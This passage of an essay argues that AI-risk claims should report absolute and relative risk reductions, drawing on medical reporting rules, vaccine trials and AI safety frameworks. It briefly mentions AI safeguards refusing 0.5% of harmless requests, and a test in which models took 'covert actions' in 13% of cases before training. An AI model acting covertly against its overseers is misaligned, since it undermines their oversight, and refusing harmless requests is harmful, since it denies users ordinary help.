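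A more serious problem is mismatched framing, in which a paper describes benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms, so the benefits look large and the harms look small. Straight Statistics' *Mismatched Framing* reports that a third of the studies covering both benefits and harms in three major journals between 2004 and 2006 did not use the same measure for both.

Gigerenzer and colleagues found a particularly bad example in a leaflet on hormone replacement therapy. It told women that the treatment protected against bowel cancer "by up to more than 50 percent", but might raise the risk of breast cancer by 0.6%, or six in 1,000. The 50% was a relative reduction, equal to fewer than six cases in 1,000, so the treatment caused more cancers than it prevented. Of 80 women who read the leaflet, 60 concluded the opposite.

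An AI developer could likewise report a benefit in relative terms and a harm in absolute terms. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to a model is an attempt at serious misuse, and new safeguards block 80% of these but also refuse 0.5% of harmless requests. The developer could write that the safeguards "cut misuse by 80% and affect only 0.5% of ordinary requests". Out of a million requests, the safeguards would block 80 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. This may well be worthwhile, since blocking one attack could matter more than irritating thousands of users, but readers need both counts to judge.

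### The rules and how well they work

CONSORT, which dates from the mid-1990s, is the main guideline for reporting randomised trials. Since 2010 it has recommended reporting both absolute and relative measures for binary outcomes, which either happen or don't, such as death. The latest revision, CONSORT (2025), still recommends both, along with the number of people analysed, the result in each group, and a measure of precision such as a 95% confidence interval.

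*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the guideline, explains why both measures are useful. Relative effects carry over better to other groups of patients, but on their own they can make a treatment's benefit seem larger than it is when the outcome is rare. One example is a trial comparing two kinds of drug that reduce stomach acid, in which 18.3% of patients died in one group and 17.5% in the other. The trial report gave both a risk ratio of 1.05 and an absolute difference of 0.93 percentage points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. (The difference is not exactly 18.3 minus 17.5, presumably because of statistical adjustments.) The interval shows that one drug may cause nearly two extra deaths per 100 patients, or none.

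GRADE, the system for rating medical evidence, has similar rules for reviews that combine many trials. Alonso-Coello and colleagues explain that, under its guidance, reviewers should report the relative effect, the risk in each group, and the difference between the two risks, with confidence intervals, for both benefits and harms. When patients' baseline risks differ, reviewers should also apply the relative effect to each recognisable risk group and state the period the risks cover. For the blood pressure drugs described earlier, a table that follows this guidance would have separate rows for patients at moderate and at mild risk.

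Patients rarely read these tables, but some use decision aids, which are leaflets or websites that describe the options for a medical choice. Richter, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?*, checked 198 Dutch aids that met the basic criteria of an international standard. These criteria cover the condition, the decision, and the good and bad features of each option, so an aid can meet them without giving numbers. The standard's longer list of quality criteria adds the probability of each outcome and the patient group and time period it applies to.

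The aids did fairly well on absolute risk, which 152 of them used. Most of the others gave no numerical probabilities. But only 68 of all the aids stated a time frame, and only 10 described the same risk both positively and negatively, for example as a chance of surviving and a chance of dying. An aid that says "5 in 100 people have a stroke" follows the best-known rule about risk by giving an absolute number, but patients can't tell whether it means in a year or in a lifetime.

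Compliance with CONSORT is much worse. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* (Rombach, Knight and colleagues, 2020) examined 200 trials published in January 2019 and found that only 8% gave both measures with confidence intervals. Another 38% gave no measure of the effect, only a p value, which indicates how surprising the result would be if the treatment did nothing. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* reports that across several audits, between 8% and 20% of trials followed the rule.

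Abstracts have improved slightly. Stang and Rothman (2023), in *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021*, used software to search 385,867 of them. Among abstracts that gave any measure of the effect on a binary outcome, the share giving both an absolute and a relative measure rose from 1.3% in 2010–2014 to 2.7% in 2015–2021. CONSORT doesn't require both in the abstract, so these figures don't strictly measure compliance, but many readers read only the abstract.

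Rombach and colleagues think part of the problem is that most statistical methods produce only one kind of estimate. Researchers may believe they need a second analysis to get the other, which creates more opportunities for a false positive. As a compromise, they suggest reporting the risk in each group alongside either measure. This would be enough for most readers and takes only a few extra words.

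Researchers can also follow the rule and still mislead readers, because an odds ratio counts as a relative measure. In a trial that Stang and Rothman describe, the outcome occurred in 95% of one group and 68% of the other. The trial's paper reported an odds ratio of 9.3, although the outcome was 1.4 times as likely in the first group. Anyone who saw the two percentages would have known that the outcome was not 9.3 times as likely.

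### When an absolute figure misleads

The British drug industry's code of practice, which Stang and Rothman quote, forbids companies to mention relative risk without absolute risk, but lets them mention absolute risk alone. The dispute over Covid-19 vaccines shows why companies should have to report both.

In Pfizer's main trial, 162 of about 18,300 people who received a placebo developed Covid-19, compared with 8 of about 18,200 who received the vaccine. The risk fell from 0.88% to 0.04%, a relative reduction of 95% and an absolute reduction of 0.84 percentage points. News reports nearly always gave the relative reduction. In 2021 Piero Olliaro and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Microbe* that people should see the absolute reductions too, and calculated them for several vaccines. Opponents of vaccination then quoted the absolute reduction of 0.84 percentage points as evidence that the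 vaccine hardly worked.

| Vaccine | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 95% | 0.84 points |
| Moderna | 94% | 1.2 points |
| AstraZeneca | 67% | 1.3 points |

Someone who chose by the last column would pick the vaccine with the lowest efficacy. The trials took place in different countries at different times, and an absolute reduction depends on how many people catch the disease during the trial. In the first Pfizer results, half of the participants had been followed for about two months or less after their second dose.

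Later results from the same trial covered up to six months. By then, 850 of about 21,000 people in the placebo group had developed Covid-19, compared with 77 of about 21,000 in the vaccine group. The relative reduction had fallen to 91%, but the absolute reduction had risen to about 3.7 points. The vaccine had become slightly less protective, but anyone who relied on the absolute figures would have thought it had become more than four times as good.

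Even the estimate of "one extra case in 7,000" was uncertain. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the doubled risk from newer pills, but regulators did not adopt that view. In 2013 the European Medicines Agency estimated 5 to 7 clots a year per 10,000 women on older pills and 9 to 12 on pills with the newer hormones. The newer pills still carried a little under twice the risk, but the absolute difference, taking the middle of each range, was about one case in 2,200, three times the 1995 estimate.

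A short forecast of AI risk is the equivalent of a short trial. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over the century, the programme that lowers it to 9% removes only about 0.01 percentage points in its first year. A critic could truthfully quote that figure to make the programme sound pointless. If the danger comes mainly from systems not yet built, the first-year figure could be close to zero even for an excellent programme, just as a vaccine prevents few cases when the virus is scarce.

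### What AI rules require

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each "systemic risk", such as a loss of human control or help with biological weapons. They may give these estimates as a range of percentages or as a word such as "moderate". The code has no equivalent of CONSORT's rule on absolute and relative measures.

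The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is meant to inform governments rather than set rules for developers, so it doesn't provide a reporting standard for AI risk.

Developers' safety frameworks mostly rely on thresholds for what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. The framework does not define "sufficiently" as a probability of harm or as a reduction in that probability.

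OpenAI does specify one kind of baseline, the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with those tools. Fixing the date is a good idea because otherwise a model's apparent risk could fall just because a rival had released something similar. But since this baseline is a set of tools and not a risk estimate, readers can't use it to calculate how much the safeguards reduce risk.

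These rules make some sense. Developers can test whether a model helps a novice, but nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, and forcing companies to publish a number might only produce bad numbers. The rules are less adequate when someone wants credit for reducing a risk. A company could comply with the EU code by rating a risk "moderate" without its safeguards and "low" with them, and a reader would not know whether the risk had halved or fallen by a factor of 100.

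### A proposed minimum statement for AI risk

The table below is a proposed list of what anyone who claims to reduce AI risk should report. It is based on the medical rules and on the evidence of how AI risk estimates go wrong, and no standards body has adopted it. The middle column shows the entries for the programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. The entries for other risks, later risk, duration and uncertainty are invented for illustration.

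| Item | Entry for the programme | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Readers may confuse extinction with a smaller disaster or a failed safety test |
| Period | From now to the end of 2100 | The absolute reduction is about a hundred times smaller over one year |
| Risk without and with the programme | 10% and 9% | Readers can calculate both measures from these |
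| Absolute change | 1 percentage point (1 in 100) | It gives the chance that the programme makes the difference |
| Relative change | A tenth of the AI risk | Readers with another baseline can apply it to their own |
| Other risks assumed | 10% over the same period, unaffected and independent | Other catastrophes may kill the people whom the programme saves |
| Later risk assumed | 1% per century from all causes | It determines how long a future the programme protects |
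| Duration of the effect | Until 2100, with no catastrophes merely postponed | A delay is worth much less than prevention |
| Uncertainty | From a 2% relative increase in AI risk to a 25% relative reduction; based on judgement | The programme may fail or do harm |

Gigerenzer and colleagues tell patients to ask what a risk is a risk of, over what time, how big it is, and whether it applies to people like them. The first few items match the first three questions. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the fourth is whether the reader accepts the baseline, so the statement should show the result at several baselines, as GRADE tables do for different groups of patients.

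| | 1% baseline | 10% baseline | 50% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk with the programme | 0.9% | 9% | 45% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.1 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Chance of making the difference | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Worst case in the range | 0.02 points worse | 0.2 points worse | 1 point worse |
| Best case in the range | 0.25 points better | 2.5 points better | 12.5 points better |
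| Total risk, including other causes | 10.9% → 10.8% | 19% → 18.1% | 55% → 50.5% |
| Value if later risk is 1% per century | 0.09 centuries | 0.9 centuries | 4.5 centuries |
| Value if later risk is 10% per century | 0.009 centuries | 0.09 centuries | 0.45 centuries |

The last two rows use the earlier model in which every century is worth the same, and measure value in centuries like this one. A reader who puts AI risk at 50% and later risk at 1% per century should value the programme 500 times as highly as one who puts them at 1% and 10%, even though both accept that the programme removes a tenth of the AI risk.

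The table assumes that the programme removes a tenth of the risk at every baseline, and whoever fills it in should justify or replace that assumption. If the programme instead eliminates one independent cause of catastrophe, the absolute reduction at a 50% baseline is only about 0.6 points.

Not every claim needs all nine items. A developer who reports that training lowered covert actions from 13% to 0.4% of test cases should name the test and give both rates, but need not discuss the risk in the year 2300. The later items become necessary when someone bases a claim about catastrophe on a test result, or uses such a claim to ask for money.

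### Are the numbers worth having?

Nobody can tell a 10% risk from a 9% risk, though reporting both figures suggests that somebody can. If one group of forecasters estimated the risk without the programme and another estimated it with the programme, each estimate could easily be wrong by several points, and the difference between them would mean very little. It is better to estimate the risk from AI and the share of it that the programme removes separately, then multiply them to get the reduction. Readers can then see that the 9% depends on two guesses, and can replace either one.

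Ranges help too, and experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020 suggest that a numerical range lowers people's trust in a figure only slightly. But a range wide enough to include both harm and a large benefit, like the one in the table, may show a funder little more than that the effect is unknown. When that is true, the funder should learn this before paying.

Leaving out the numbers would also make mistakes harder to find. A forecaster could spot the wrong baseline in Hazem's career estimate only because Hazem had stated it separately from the final result.

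The lack of an agreed baseline is a more fundamental objection, and the medical rules only partly answer it. GRADE can list several baselines because doctors know roughly which patients belong to which group, but nobody can say whether the 1% or the 50% baseline applies to the world. The statement can't settle that, but it can show the disagreement, which a single number would hide. It also limits the common trick of quoting a high baseline to show that AI is dangerous and a relative reduction to show that a project works, without multiplying the two to get the absolute reduction.

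Some organisations may be unwilling to name a baseline, perhaps for legal reasons or because they think all such numbers are meaningless. They could still write "we estimate that this removes a tenth of the AI risk, whatever that risk is". This statement would be incomplete under the proposal, but "a tenth of" makes clear that the reduction is not ten percentage points.

### Length and compliance

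Medical researchers often ignore a rule that asks for two numbers, so AI researchers may well ignore one that asks for nine items. The statement is fairly short when written out, though. For the programme it takes fewer than 90 words:

> We estimate that this programme would lower the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by the end of 2100 from 10% to 9%, a reduction of one percentage point, or a tenth of the risk. We assume that other causes pose a 10% risk over the same period, that the total risk is 1% per century afterwards, and that the programme has no effect after 2100. These figures are judgements, and the programme might remove a quarter of the risk or raise it slightly.

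A headline or a fundraising email has no room even for that. The most useful part to keep is "from 10% to 9% by 2100", with the outcome named, because readers can work out both the absolute and the relative change from it. The rest can go in a linked document. Rombach and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for trials. Including the date also avoids the fault of the Dutch decision aids that gave a risk without a time period.

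Guidelines alone probably won't be enough. Many journals endorse CONSORT, yet the audits show that most of them publish papers that break this rule. AI safety funders are in a stronger position than journal editors because they can refuse to read an application until the form is complete. A few large funders could make the statement normal within a year or two by adding it to their application forms. They would also have to check the entries, since applicants would soon learn which baselines and durations win grants.

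### Using the more persuasive figure on purpose

Some campaigners might accept all of this and still prefer the relative figure. If the public underrates AI risk, a number that makes people take it more seriously could lead to better decisions, even if it persuades them partly because it sounds large. Public health campaigns sometimes rely on similar reasoning. The argument is uncomfortable but deserves consideration, because a campaigner who loses support by being scrupulous may leave everyone in greater danger.

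But it is unclear whether people underrate the probability. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American's estimate of extinction risk was several times the superforecasters'. People may give the risk too little priority, but training in how to weigh probabilities didn't change that, so a more impressive percentage might not either.

Danes who considered a heart pill were insensitive to the size of the relative reduction in risk. If donors are too, a campaign that trains them to respond to relative figures will raise money for weak projects as readily as for strong ones, and money for AI safety is limited.

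Opponents can also choose whichever figure persuades people. A company that wanted to avoid a safety law could truthfully say that the law would lower the risk by "only a tenth of a percentage point per decade", which is about what the programme achieves if the danger is spread evenly over the century. Campaigners who have defended this practice would have little basis for objecting.

The pill scare also shows that a warning can alarm people more than intended. The committee wanted women to see a doctor and perhaps change brands, but it could not control how strongly they reacted. In the debate, Simon Hughes cited a survey of 1,300 users of the newer pills, which found that the episode had shaken the confidence of half of them. Exaggerated fear of AI could similarly lead a government to adopt a hasty rule that does more harm than good, or make people less willing to believe the next warning.

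Under this standard, campaigners can still write that a programme "cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth", as long as the same sentence includes "from 10% to 9%".
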